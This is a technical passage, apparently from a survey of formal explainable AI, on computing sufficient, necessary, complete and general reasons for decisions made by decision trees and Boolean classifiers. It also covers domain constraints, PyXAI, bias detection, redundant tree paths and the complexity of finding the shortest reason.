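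Current solvers handle formulas of this kind well. In 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues encoded boosted-tree models with 50 trees per class, each three or four levels deep. The largest encoding had about 10,000 variables and 103,000 clauses. The researchers explained 3,755 predictions, taking 1.5 seconds on average to find a sufficient reason.

### Constraints between features

An exactly-one constraint excludes combinations of Boolean values that no input can have. Domain knowledge can exclude combinations of feature values in the same way. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024) distinguishes constraints that forbid a combination, such as being both male and pregnant, from dependencies, in which some values determine others. It also mentions constraints across several instances, such as a rule that no two students share an ID number, but the constraints discussed here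 apply to single instances.

In *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2022) treat a classifier as a partial function, undefined on impossible instances. A term is an implicant if every possible instance it covers gets the decision. They prove that the resulting sufficient reasons are exactly those of the formula "constraint implies class formula", so any existing algorithm can compute them. Choi and colleagues had used the same formula for exactly-one constraints.

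In one of their examples, a company's classifier shortlists every graduate who took knowledge representation and either logic or probability. The decision to shortlist someone who took all three has two sufficient reasons: "knowledge representation and logic" and "knowledge representation and probability". But the university admits students to knowledge representation only if they have taken logic or artificial intelligence, and artificial intelligence requires probability. Anyone who took knowledge representation must therefore have taken logic or probability too. Once this constraint is included, "took knowledge representation" is the only sufficient reason.

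Gorji and Rubin prove that every sufficient reason found without the constraint is at least as narrow as some sufficient reason found with it. Adding the constraint can therefore shorten the shortest reason for a decision but never lengthen it. For example, if a classifier outputs yes only when all n features are true, and the first feature implies all the others, the reason for a yes shrinks from n conditions to one.

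They tested the method on a decision tree that predicts recovery six months after a head injury. They trained the tree with data on 6,945 patients, and it was right in about 76% of test cases. Six of its eleven features are categorical, and they encoded these as one-hot variables. For one patient with a positive prediction, the path through the tree has five conditions. Without the constraints, the only sufficient reason has four conditions: not in age group 6, not in age group 7, motor response 5 and pupil reaction 1. With the constraints, there is also a sufficient reason with three: age group 1, motor response 5 and pupil reaction 1.

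The shorter reason covers fewer patients because "age group 1" excludes four groups that the longer one allows. Gorji and Rubin report both, since they see no basis for preferring one. Choi and colleagues keep only negative terms, which would favour the wider condition because a literal is then measured by the values it excludes. When Gorji and Rubin instead joined the constraint to the formula with AND, the patient's only reason listed every variable.

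In this tree, all but 5,440 of the 109,120 instances had a reason with one or two conditions. The shortest reasons for the remaining 5,440 had the following sizes.

| Conditions in the shortest reason | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 56% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% |
| 5 | 44% | 7% |

A second experiment used finished games of tic-tac-toe and a tree that predicts whether the player with the crosses has won. For a board with crosses filling the top row, ignoring the constraints gives eight reasons, some of which state both that a cell has a cross and that it has no nought. The constraint that no cell holds both removes this repetition. Gorji and Rubin then added the rule that the players take turns and crosses go first. One of the new reasons is that three particular cells are empty and a corner has a nought. This guarantees the prediction that crosses won but doesn't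 mention any crosses, so it will puzzle a reader who does not have the rules in mind.

The guarantee also holds only for instances that satisfy the constraint, because Gorji and Rubin assume that no others occur. The risk of a violation is small for "at least 40 implies at least 30", which is true by definition. It is larger for a rule extracted from data, because a new applicant may break it.

Constraints can also make explanations harder to compute. Audemard and colleagues prove that, under arbitrary constraints, finding even one sufficient reason for a decision tree's decision is NP-hard, even if the tree has only one test. Threshold constraints don't cause this difficulty, because each of their clauses has only two literals. All the necessary reasons for a decision can still be listed in polynomial time. With exactly-one constraints, finding one sufficient or one necessary reason remains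 easy. But if the features have three or more values, the number of necessary reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features, because each combination of new values counts as a separate way to flip the decision.

### How PyXAI handles thresholds on the same feature

*PyXAI*, by Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, presents a Python library that explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. The library gives each condition in a model, such as "income is at least 30", its own Boolean variable. PyXAI's *Sufficient Reasons* defines a sufficient reason as a prime implicant over these variables that is true of the instance.

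By default, PyXAI does not account for relationships between thresholds on the same feature. Its documentation includes a 574-node tree that predicts reoffending from 11 features, which become 48 Boolean variables. One sufficient reason has four literals but is displayed as three conditions, one of them "number of priors at most 0.5". The fourth literal is probably a higher threshold on the number of priors, which the lower one already implies. The explanation is correct but longer than necessary.

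A necessary reason can lead to an impossible result. PyXAI's *Theories* shows this with a small model in which an applicant gets a loan if her income is at least 30 (in thousands), or if it is at least 20 and she has repaid an earlier loan. An applicant with an income of 18 and no repaid loan asks what would have to change. PyXAI's shortest answer is to flip only the condition "income is at least 30", but her income would then have to be both at least 30 and below 20.

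The user can prevent this by declaring which features are numbers, which are categories and which are yes/no. PyXAI then adds the matching constraints, known in PyXAI as a domain theory. In the loan example, it then returns two necessary reasons. The applicant can raise her income to at least 30, or raise it to at least 20 and repay a loan. Without these constraints, PyXAI missed the second option because it searched for the shortest answer, and the impossible one required flipping only one Boolean variable.

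The documentation also applies the theory to a forest of 100 trees trained on credit-card applications, where 14 features produce 1,378 Boolean variables. PyXAI combines the thresholds in an explanation into ranges, such as "A3 above 44 and at most 50", and gives a single value for each category. A numeric feature can therefore have a lower limit, an upper limit or both, but its range cannot have a gap.

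This treatment of thresholds has led to a dispute over whether PyXAI's explanations are correct. In 2025, Xuanxiang Huang and colleagues reported many faulty explanations. PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*, admitting one error in how the library broke ties between the trees of a forest. The *Release Notes* list the fix under version 1.1.1. The developers attributed most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions, because their critics build explanations from the exact feature values of the instance, while PyXAI builds them from the conditions in the model. They added that some of the faulty necessary reasons disappear once the domain theory is switched on.

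The developers' example is a model that approves a medication for patients who are over 5 and at most 30, or over 5 and unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, PyXAI gives both rules as sufficient reasons. By the critics' definition, the only sufficient reason is "age = 25", and the second rule is an error because it includes vaccination when age alone is enough. The two rules are the model's prime implicants when literals can be widened, so PyXAI's answer is correct by that standard. Ji and Darwiche also allow widening, but they would drop the second rule too, because they reject an explanation if another one uses only some of its features.

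## Deriving the reasons for one decision from the class formula

A class formula covers every instance in a class, so many of its prime implicants may be irrelevant to the instance being explained. It is easier to narrow the formula to that instance first and then look for prime implicants. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) calls the narrowed formula the complete reason.

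### The complete reason

The complete reason for a decision is the OR of all its sufficient reasons. The lender's applicant AB¬C has collateral and an income and wants a small loan. The sufficient reasons for the decision on this applicant are AB and B¬C, so the complete reason is AB ∨ B¬C, or equivalently B(A ∨ ¬C). In words, the applicant has an income and either has collateral or wants a small loan.

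Darwiche equivalently defines the complete reason as the weakest formula that guarantees the decision and combines only the instance's own values, using AND and OR. Without the restriction to the instance's own values, the weakest formula would be the class formula, so every approved applicant would get the same explanation.

The complete reason usually covers only part of the class. The lender also approves an applicant who has collateral but no income and wants a large loan, but the complete reason, B(A ∨ ¬C), is false for this applicant. The two applicants share only A, collateral, which does not guarantee approval on its own. Darwiche and Ji prove that, in general, an instance satisfies the complete reason if and only if the values it shares with the original instance are enough to guarantee the decision.

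The prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the sufficient reasons. All literals in the complete reason come from one instance, so no feature appears with two different values. The consensus rule therefore doesn't apply, because it finds missing prime implicants by combining terms that disagree on a feature.

The necessary reasons come from the prime implicates. An implicate of a formula is a clause that is true whenever the formula is true, and it is prime if no stronger clause is also an implicate. The formula B(A ∨ ¬C) has two prime implicates. B gives the applicant's first necessary reason, the income, and A ∨ ¬C gives the second, the collateral together with the small loan.

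A clause becomes false only when every value in it changes. The complete reason is then false too, so the values outside the clause do not force the decision, and some change to the values in the clause must flip it. Because the clause is prime, changing only some of its values never flips the decision.

In 2020 Darwiche and Hirth used "necessary reason" more narrowly, to mean a decision's only sufficient reason. Darwiche and Ji gave the term its present meaning in 2022.

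### Detecting a biased decision

Darwiche and Hirth illustrate the complete reason with a classifier that admits students to an academic programme. It has five yes/no features: whether the applicant passed the entrance exam (E), is applying for the first time (F), has good grades (G), has work experience (W) and comes from a rich hometown (R). The class formula for admission is

(E ∨ G)(E ∨ R)(E ∨ W)(F ∨ R)(¬F ∨ G ∨ W)

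One applicant, whom Darwiche and Ji call Luna, passed the exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich hometown and has applied before. The classifier admits her, and the complete reason is

R(E ∨ G)(E ∨ W)(¬F ∨ G ∨ W)

R stands alone as a factor, so it belongs to every sufficient reason. If Luna did not come from a rich hometown, the classifier would refuse her, and the only sufficient reason would be ¬F¬R, which means she has applied before and is not from a rich hometown.

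Darwiche and Hirth call features protected if they should not affect the decision. A decision is biased if changing only protected features can flip it. They prove that a decision is biased if and only if every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. A sufficient reason with no protected features guarantees the decision whatever values those features take. Without such a reason, the unprotected values do not guarantee the decision, so some change to the protected features flips it.

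The test replaces every unprotected literal in the complete reason with *true* and checks whether the result is always true. For Luna, the result is R, which can be false, so the decision is biased. The check takes time linear in the size of the complete reason and does not require a list of the sufficient reasons.

Two other applicants, Robin and April, also passed the exam and have good grades and work experience. The classifier admits both.

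| Applicant | First application | Rich hometown | Sufficient reasons | Biased decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | no | yes | EGR, EWR, E¬FR, GWR | yes |
| Robin | yes | yes | EFG, EFW, EGR, EWR, GWR | no |
| April | yes | no | EFG, EFW | no |

Robin would be admitted from any hometown, because EFG and EFW do not mention it. But his other reasons prove that the classifier is biased against someone else. GWR is minimal, so good grades and work experience do not guarantee admission without the rich hometown. An applicant who has both but failed the exam is admitted only from a rich hometown. April's reasons do not reveal this bias, so a classifier can be biased even when a decision is unbiased and its reasons omit the protected feature.

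The test covers only features that the user has marked as protected. If a classifier relies on postcodes and the user marks only ethnicity, the test finds nothing, even if postcodes predict ethnicity well.

Darwiche and Hirth also use the complete reason to check statements of the form "the decision would be the same even if …, because …". They change the values in the "even if" part and compute the complete reason for the new instance. For example, the classifier would admit April even if she had no work experience, because she passed the exam, is applying for the first time and has good grades. The complete reason is then EFG.

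### The quantification operator

A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, so listing them all is a poor way to find the complete reason. In *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, Darwiche and Marquis (2021) derive the complete reason from the class formula with an operator called universal literal quantification.

The operator relies on conditioning, which fixes a feature at one value. In f|x, every literal on X that allows the value x becomes *true* and every other literal on X becomes *false*. For a yes/no feature, the operator is

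∀x · f = (f|x) ∧ (x ∨ f|¬x)

An instance with the value x satisfies the resulting formula if it is in the class, while an instance with the other value satisfies it only if it would be in the class with either value of X. Applying the operator to every value of the instance being explained, in any order, produces the complete reason for the decision.

For the lender's formula AC ∨ B¬C and the applicant AB¬C, fixing C at "no" leaves B and fixing it at "yes" leaves A. This gives

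∀¬C · f = B ∧ (¬C ∨ A)

This is already the complete reason, and quantifying A and B does not change it.

If a feature has more than two values, the definition has one part for each value x_j other than the instance's value x_i:

∀x_i · f = (f|x_i) ∧ (x_i ∨ f|x_j) ∧ …

Darwiche and Marquis describe the operator as selecting the instances of a class whose membership doesn't depend on any value that differs from the explained instance's. George Boole quantified whole variables in this way in 1854, but AI researchers have mostly used existential quantification, which removes information about a variable from a formula.

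### When the operator runs in linear time

Each use of the definition copies the formula at least once, so applying it to many features can make the formula exponentially larger. Some formulas allow a shortcut, because the operator can always be applied separately to the parts of an AND, and to the parts of an OR if they share no features. A formula is or-decomposable if the parts of every OR in it share no features.

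If a formula is or-decomposable, the operator can be applied directly to its literals. For yes/no features, it keeps the literals that are true of the instance and replaces the others with *false*, which takes linear time. For features with more than two values, a literal such as X∈{x1,x2} becomes X=x2 if x2 is the instance's value.

Every CNF over yes/no features is or-decomposable, because a clause has at most one literal for each feature. Removing every literal that is false for Luna from the class formula therefore gives her complete reason in one pass. The only such literal is F. Removing it turns F ∨ R into R, which makes E ∨ R redundant.

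The shortcut fails for AC ∨ B¬C because both terms contain the variable C. Removing the literal C would delete the term AC, leaving only B¬C and losing the sufficient reason AB.

Darwiche and Hirth's original method solves this problem for circuits in which every OR is a choice on one feature, such as (C ∧ A) ∨ (¬C ∧ B), and the parts of every AND share no features. It has two steps:

1. To each OR, add a third option that joins what remains of the other two when the tested feature is left out. In the example, this adds A ∧ B.
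2. Replace every literal that is false for the instance with *false*. This leaves (¬C ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ B).

Both steps take linear time, as does converting an ordered decision diagram into such a circuit. However, the method needs a circuit for the class of the decision, and negating this kind of circuit may take a lot of computation. A lender who wants to explain refusals as well as approvals may therefore have to compile a second circuit.

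### Closed forms for trees and graphs

For decision trees and graphs, Darwiche and Ji write down the complete reason directly. They use the recursion that produces the class formula and change only the part for each edge:

- If the instance's value of X leads along another edge of the same node, the part is (formula of the child) ∨ X=v, where v is the instance's value.
- Otherwise, the part is just the formula of the child.

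An edge that the instance does not take can be ignored if X keeps its value, but if X is free to change, the child at the end of that edge must also guarantee the class.

The running tree classifies the input X = 3, Y = 12 as YES. Its intervals are x2 (from 2 up to 6) and y2 (at least −7). The recursion gives:

1. The node that tests Y has the formula Y=y2.
2. The lower node that tests X has the formula X=x2.
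3. The root has the formula (Y=y2 ∨ X=x2) ∧ X=x2, which simplifies to X=x2.

The complete reason is X=x2, so this is also the only sufficient reason and the only necessary reason.

The class formula of such a tree may not be or-decomposable, because a path can test X more than once. But its literals on X get wider further down a path, and Darwiche and Ji prove that this is enough to apply the operator to each part of an OR separately. The resulting complete reason is or-decomposable and takes linear time to build. Since it has only one literal for each feature, Boolean algorithms can process it without a one-hot encoding or exactly-one constraints.

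With a small change to the method, necessary reasons can show what to change in an input to reach a chosen class. Suppose an input in class c2 would move to c1 if its first feature changed and to c3 if its second feature changed. Each feature is a necessary reason for c2. To find how to reach c3, Darwiche and Ji mark every leaf except those for c3 as *true* and compute the complete reason for "not c3". The only necessary reason for "not c3" is the second feature.

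### What single values leave out

The sufficient reason X=x2 is correct, but it does not show that X could also drop below 2, as long as Y stays at −7 or above. Sometimes the complete reason is no more general than the instance. In Darwiche's example, the tree for age and BMI classifies a 42-year-old with a BMI of 28 as YES. The complete reason is "age at least 40 and BMI from 27 up to 30", which repeats the intervals of the instance. But the tree would also classify as YES anyone aged 18 or over with a BMI of at least 27, or aged 40 or over with a BMI of at least 25.

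To illustrate the problem, Ji and Darwiche use a classifier that identifies patients susceptible to a disease. It never flags anyone under 55. For patients aged 55 or over, the decision depends on weight and blood type.

| | A | B | AB | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Underweight** | yes | yes | yes | no |
| **Normal weight** | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Overweight** | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Susan is over 55 and overweight, and her blood type is A. The classifier flags her for two sufficient reasons: "55 or over and blood type A" and "55 or over and overweight". The first reason does not show that blood type B would have had the same effect.

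The necessary reasons are even less informative. One is her age, and the other is her weight together with her blood type. Of the six ways to change both weight and blood type, only three flip the decision: underweight with type O, normal weight with type AB, and normal weight with type O. The second reason guarantees that at least one of the six works, but not which one.

### The general reason

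Ji and Darwiche's general reason is the weakest formula that guarantees the decision and uses only literals that are true of the instance. These literals may allow several values, such as "blood type A or B" for Susan. The general reason is never stronger than the complete reason, and the two are equivalent if every feature is yes/no.

Their selection operator for a value x turns a formula f into

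f ∧ (f|x)

An instance satisfies this if it is in the class and stays in it when X is set to x. After selection on all of the explained instance's values, the formula covers the members of the class that stay in it when any of their values are changed to match that instance. The complete reason is stricter because it also requires them to stay in the class when the values that differ from that instance's are changed to anything else.

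The same shortcut applies to or-decomposable formulas, except that a literal stays unchanged if it allows the instance's value. Trees and graphs again have a closed form. It differs from the recursion for the class formula only at edges that include the instance's value, where the part is just the child's formula. For any other edge, the part is still (formula of the child) ∨ X∉S.

For X = 3, Y = 12, this gives

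(Y=y2 ∨ X∈{x2,x3}) ∧ X∈{x1,x2}

This is the class formula for YES. Each of the three YES cells in the tree's grid stays YES if X is changed to x2 or Y to y2, so selection removes none of them. The general reason for this input is therefore the same formula that the restriction on literals was meant to rule out as an explanation. For the input X = 0, Y = 12, however, the general reason is X∈{x1,x2} ∧ Y=y2, which leaves out the YES cell x2, y1 because changing X to x1 there would lead to NO.

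### General sufficient and necessary reasons

A general sufficient reason is a prime implicant of the general reason, subject to one more condition: no other prime implicant may use only some of its features. Susan has two:

- 55 or over, and overweight
- 55 or over, and blood type A or B

General necessary reasons are prime implicates of the general reason, with the same condition on features. Susan has three:

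- 55 or over
- overweight, or blood type A, B or AB
- underweight or overweight, or blood type A or B

Susan would violate one of these clauses only if every condition in it were false for her. She would violate "overweight, or blood type A, B or AB" if her blood type were O and she were underweight or of normal weight. She would violate "underweight or overweight, or blood type A or B" if she were of normal weight and her blood type were AB or O. Together, these cases cover exactly the three combinations of weight and blood type that flip the decision. Ji and Darwiche prove that every way of violating a general necessary reason flips the decision, whereas a simple necessary reason only guarantees that some way does.

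General reasons can also distinguish two classifiers that have the same simple reasons for a decision. Ji and Darwiche give a second classifier that flags Susan for the same simple sufficient and necessary reasons as the first. Its general sufficient reasons are "55 or over, and blood type A or O" and "55 or over, and normal weight or overweight". A patient of Susan's age and weight would learn from these general reasons that the two classifiers treat other people differently.

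### Computing the prime implicants

Ji and Darwiche's algorithm for the general sufficient reasons starts at the literals of the closed form and works upwards. It computes a set of terms for each part of the formula:

1. A literal gives a set containing just that literal. *True* gives a set with the empty term, and *false* gives an empty set.
2. For an AND, join every term from one part with every term from the other.
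3. For an OR, put the terms from both parts into one set.
4. After each AND or OR, delete any term that implies another term in the set.
5. Delete terms that use unnecessary features, as explained below.

Parts that occur several times are processed once and stored.

For a formula in general, step 3 would miss prime implicants that only consensus can find. In the closed form, each OR joins a literal on X to a formula whose literals on X all include that literal's values and more, so consensus produces no further prime implicants.

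When X = 3 and Y = 12, the general reason is the class formula, so the first four steps give X∈{x1,x2} ∧ Y=y2 and X=x2, the two prime implicants already found for that formula.

Step 5 compares the features in each pair of terms. It deletes a term if another term uses only some of its features and at least one of the extra features occurs nowhere in the formula outside the part being processed. Without the second condition, the algorithm could delete too much, because a later AND might add the extra feature to the other term as well. At the top of the formula, no features remain outside, so Step 5 deletes every term with unnecessary features. In the example, it deletes X∈{x1,x2} ∧ Y=y2 and leaves X=x2.

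### The resolution rule for prime implicates

The general necessary reasons require a CNF of the general reason, followed by resolution. Boolean resolution takes the clauses A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C and derives B ∨ C. Ji and Darwiche extend the rule to features with several values. Given two clauses with literals on X, where neither literal's set of values contains the other's, the new clause has

- the intersection of the two sets as its literal on X, and
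- all the other literals of both clauses, joined by OR.

If the intersection is empty, the resulting clause does not contain X, as in the Boolean rule. Clauses that are always true can be ignored. Repeating the rule until it yields no new clauses, and deleting every clause that follows from another, leaves exactly the prime implicates. The rule is the dual of consensus.

The general reason for X = 3, Y = 12 is already a CNF with two clauses, Y=y2 ∨ X∈{x2,x3} and X∈{x1,x2}. The sets {x2,x3} and {x1,x2} have only x2 in common, so resolution derives

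Y=y2 ∨ X=x2

This is stronger than Y=y2 ∨ X∈{x2,x3} and replaces it, so the prime implicates are X∈{x1,x2} and Y=y2 ∨ X=x2. Only X∈{x1,x2} is a general necessary reason, because the other clause also contains Y. Violating this reason by raising X to 6 or more will flip the decision.

Ji and Darwiche can discard clauses with unnecessary features after every resolution step instead of waiting until the end, because such clauses can only produce others with unnecessary features. All the literals in a general reason allow the instance's value, so the intersection of two literals for the same feature is never empty, and resolution never removes a feature.

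### Whether to keep explanations with extra features

For X = 3, Y = 12, Choi and colleagues accept both X=x2 and X∈{x1,x2} ∧ Y=y2 as explanations. They regard an explanation as an abstraction of the instance that weakens the instance's values as far as possible while still guaranteeing the decision. Neither explanation covers the other, since X = 3, Y = −20 satisfies only the first and X = 0, Y = 12 satisfies only the second. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that "explanation" is such a broad notion that any definition will probably seem too narrow to someone.

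Ji and Darwiche reject X∈{x1,x2} ∧ Y=y2 as redundant because it relies on two of the instance's values, X=x2 and Y=y2, although X=x2 is enough for the decision. They also want general sufficient reasons to correspond to simple ones. Narrowing each literal in a general sufficient reason to the instance's value always gives a simple sufficient reason, and every simple sufficient reason can be obtained this way. The rejected term breaks this correspondence, because narrowing it gives X=x2 ∧ Y=y2, from which Y=y2 can be dropped.

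Their argument about necessary reasons is similar. One way to violate the clause Y=y2 ∨ X=x2 is to raise X to 6 or more and lower Y below −7, but raising X alone would be enough to change the decision.

But discarding these explanations loses information. The reader cannot tell from X=x2 alone that X may fall below 2 without changing the decision, as long as Y stays at −7 or above. The discarded clause also covers a way to flip the decision that the remaining clause misses, which is to lower X below 2 and Y below −7. Both changes are needed, because neither is enough alone. This could be the only option for someone who can lower X but cannot raise it.

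Ji and Darwiche point out that joining the general sufficient reasons with OR does not always recover the general reason, so the general reason may contain further information. Darwiche's tutorial uses some of this information in an example where the classifier has the same table for weight and blood type as Susan's but tests for diabetes instead of age. The classifier flags Rob, an underweight diabetic with blood type A. One justification that Darwiche reads from the general reason is that Rob has diabetes, is not of normal weight and does not have blood type O. This is not a general sufficient reason, because "diabetes, and blood type A or B" is sufficient without any condition on weight.

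Both kinds of explanation guarantee the decision. Ji and Darwiche's condition is useful for learning which features mattered, and Choi and colleagues' definition for learning how far the values could have changed without changing the decision. Software can offer both, because the algorithm returns every prime implicant of the general reason if it skips step 5.

*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) adopts Ji and Darwiche's condition and computes general reasons in linear time from or-decomposable formulas. In its example of a patient diagnosed with one of several types of disease, one general sufficient reason is that blood pressure is low or high and heart rate is normal or high.

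## The cost of finding one, the shortest or every sufficient reason for a tree's decision

The path from a decision tree's root to a leaf lists conditions that guarantee the decision, but it often includes conditions that the decision does not need. Many people regard a tree as its own explanation because anyone can read these conditions. Leo Breiman, one of the statisticians who developed tree learning, gave trees an "A+" for interpretability in 2001.

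### Redundant conditions on a path

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, begin with a tree for "x1 or x2". The tree tests x1 and returns yes if it is true; otherwise it tests x2 and returns yes if that is true. When x1 is false and x2 is true, the path has two conditions, "x1 is false" and "x2 is true", although the second is enough for a yes. They call such a path redundant. Pruning cannot remove the redundancy, because any tree for this function has to test one of the two features first. They found the same tree in a textbook, where x1 is "y is above 0.73" and x2 is "x is above 0.64".

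The gap between a path and a sufficient reason can be much larger. Suppose a classifier answers yes if x1 and x2 are both true, or x3 and x4 are both true, and so on for each pair. A tree with no unnecessary nodes tests the pairs in order. If the first feature of every pair is true but the second is true only in the last pair, the path contains every feature, even though the last pair alone is a sufficient reason. With 20 features, the path has 18 more conditions than the two that are needed.

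To measure how common redundancy is, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with ITI, which grows a tree and then prunes it, and with the optimal-tree method of the commercial package Interpretable AI, whose trees they limited to six levels. On average, 47% of the paths in the ITI trees and 32% of those in the Interpretable AI trees were redundant. The table shows the results for the five datasets used to compare LIME and Anchors in the first section. "Inputs covered" is the share of all possible inputs that follow a redundant path.

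| Dataset | Redundant paths, Interpretable AI | Inputs covered | Redundant paths, ITI | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 33% | 25% | 75% | 91% |
| lending | 73% | 80% | 69% | 80% |
| recidivism | 28% | 22% | 53% | 38% |
| compas | 17% | 8% | 66% | 43% |
| german | 38% | 10% | 46% | 13% |

Deeper trees tend to have more redundancy. On the adult data, ITI's tree has 17 levels and 255 paths, while the other tree has six levels and 42 paths. Across the 30 datasets that Izza and colleagues report in detail, the average share of unnecessary conditions on a redundant ITI path ranged from 9% to 65%, and one path had 83%. The "inputs covered" columns count every possible input equally, so the share of real people who follow a redundant path may be higher or lower.

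Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, also found redundant paths in trees from learners that guarantee an optimal result, and in trees printed in textbooks and surveys. They prove that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without redundancy. The lender's function belongs to this class because each of the four paths in its tree (AC, B¬C, ¬AC and ¬B¬C) is a prime implicant of f or of its complement.

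### Explaining the path or the instance

One way to shorten an explanation is to remove unnecessary conditions from the path. Another is to start from all the feature values of the instance and remove the unnecessary ones. Izza and colleagues distinguish the two because they can give different results.

The applicant AB¬C follows the path B¬C. Nothing can be removed from this path, so it is a sufficient reason. The other sufficient reason, AB, includes collateral (A), which the path never tests, so only the second method can find it.

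The path's conditions can also be weaker than the instance's values. In the earlier tree for age and BMI, a 25-year-old with a BMI of 32 follows the path "age from 18 up to 40, BMI at least 27". Both conditions are necessary on this path, since the tree answers no for a 16-year-old with a BMI of 28. But the 25-year-old's BMI is at least 30, which guarantees a yes at any age, so the explanation of the instance needs only BMI, while the explanation of the path needs both features. However, the explanation of the path applies to everyone who reaches the same leaf, so software can compute it once and store it.

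### Disagreement sets

To guarantee a decision, an explanation has to rule out every leaf of another class. The features on which the instance disagrees with the path to such a leaf form the leaf's disagreement set. If a path tests a feature several times, the instance disagrees on that feature when its value fails at least one of the tests.

A set of features guarantees the decision if and only if it contains at least one feature from every disagreement set:

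- If it contains none of the features in some leaf's set, all its values are allowed on the path to that leaf. The other features can then change so that the input reaches the leaf, and the decision changes.
- If it contains a feature from every set, the fixed value of that feature blocks the path to each leaf of another class.

A sufficient reason is therefore a minimal set of features that overlaps with every disagreement set. Mathematicians call this a minimal hitting set.

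Take the function "A and (B or C)", where A, B and C can be any yes/no features, and an instance in which all three are true. A tree for this function first tests A and answers no if it is false. It then tests B and answers yes if it is true. Otherwise it tests C and gives C's value as the answer. The tree has two leaves for no:

- The path to the first is ¬A, so its disagreement set is {A}.
- The path to the second is A¬B¬C, so its disagreement set is {B, C}.

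A sufficient reason must contain A and either B or C, so the sufficient reasons are {A, B} and {A, C}. Joining the clauses A and (B ∨ C) with "and" gives A(B ∨ C), which is the complete reason from the previous section.

The disagreement sets also show why a long path can have a short reason. In a tree for the function "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)", the path for an instance in which only x2 is false tests all four features. The tree has four leaves labeled "no".

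| Path to a leaf for no | Disagreement set |
|---|---|
| ¬x1 ¬x3 | {x1, x3} |
| ¬x1 x3 ¬x4 | {x1, x4} |
| x1 ¬x2 ¬x3 | {x3} |
| x1 ¬x2 x3 ¬x4 | {x4} |

Because of the last two sets, every reason must contain x3 and x4. These two features also cover the first two sets, so the only sufficient reason is {x3, x4}.

The method works the same way for features with more values. In the running tree, the input X = 3, Y = 12 conflicts with one NO leaf on both X and Y, and with the other only on X, so the only sufficient reason is X=x2, as before.

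### Finding one sufficient reason

For a tree, the deletion procedure from the first section can find one sufficient reason without a solver. It checks each deletion by walking through the tree's nodes. At a feature that is still fixed, the walk follows the branch for the instance's value, and at a dropped feature, it follows every branch. If the walk reaches a leaf of another class, the procedure must put back the last feature it dropped.

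In the example with four features, Izza and colleagues try the features in the order x4, x3, x2, x1. Dropping x4 would let the walk reach the last leaf in the table, and dropping x3 would let it reach the third, so both must stay. They can drop x2 and then x1, because x3 and x4 still block all four leaves.

One pass through the features is enough, because if fixing some features guarantees the decision, fixing more still guarantees it. A feature that is needed while many others are fixed is therefore still needed when fewer are.

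Each walk takes time linear in the size of the tree, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time. In the 2020 experiments, removing the redundancy took 0.06 seconds per tree on average for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI. A version that used a SAT solver was generally at least ten times slower.

*On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to decision graphs, including ordered decision diagrams. A graph can have exponentially many paths, but the walk has to visit each node only once. It checks only which branches match the instance and which leaves have the same class.

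Other classifiers that look easy to read lack this advantage. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, prove that finding one sufficient reason is coNP-hard for a set of if-then rules, even if no rule has more than three conditions. The rules can overlap, and even checking whether they together cover every possible input is coNP-hard.

### Finding the shortest reason

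Which sufficient reason the deletion procedure returns depends on the order in which it tries to delete features, and the possible results can differ greatly in length. For example, a tree for the function "x, or all of y1 to y20" needs only 21 test nodes. When every feature is true, the sufficient reasons are {x} and the set of all twenty y features. If the procedure tries x first, it drops x and returns the twenty y features.

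Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding a shortest sufficient reason for a tree's decision is NP-hard. Ordyniak and colleagues prove it by a reduction from the hitting set problem. Given a list of committees, this problem asks whether some group of at most k people includes a member of every committee. It is a standard NP-hard problem, and a tree can encode it:

1. Create a yes/no feature for each person.
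2. Build a tree that answers yes only if the features that are true are exactly the members of one committee. The number of nodes is at most twice the number of committees times the number of people, plus one.
3. Ask for an explanation of the decision on the instance in which every feature is false, which is a no.

Each yes leaf belongs to one committee, and the instance disagrees with the path to that leaf on exactly the members of that committee. The disagreement sets are therefore the committees, so a shortest sufficient reason is a smallest group with at least one member from each. A fast method for finding shortest reasons would also solve the committee problem quickly.

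Finding a shortest reason is still easier for a tree than for an arbitrary formula, because one can check a proposed reason in polynomial time. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, leave the search to a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies every compulsory clause and as many optional clauses as possible. The compulsory clauses are the disagreement sets, and each optional clause is satisfied by leaving out one feature. For "A and (B or C)", the compulsory clauses are (A) and (B ∨ C), so the solver can leave out only one feature, either B or C.

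*EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) generalises this approach with a query language in which users define the explanation they want and an order of preference, such as "fewer features first". The preferred explanation can be computed with a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver. This applies to trees and to any other representation on which one can check in polynomial time whether fixing some feature values forces a decision, including many compiled circuits.

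Searching for the shortest reason may bring little benefit over the deletion procedure. Audemard and colleagues compared the two kinds of reason on 90 datasets. For each dataset they trained ten trees with the standard settings of the scikit-learn library, which set no limit on depth, and explained up to 100 decisions per tree. They give detailed results for 12 of the larger datasets. In 11 of these, the reasons from the deletion procedure had the same median and maximum length as the shortest reasons. In the twelfth, recidivism, the median was 14 conditions for the deletion procedure and 13 for the shortest reasons. The procedure does much better on these trees than in the worst case, although identical medians do not prove that every reason was as short as possible.

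### How many sufficient reasons there can be

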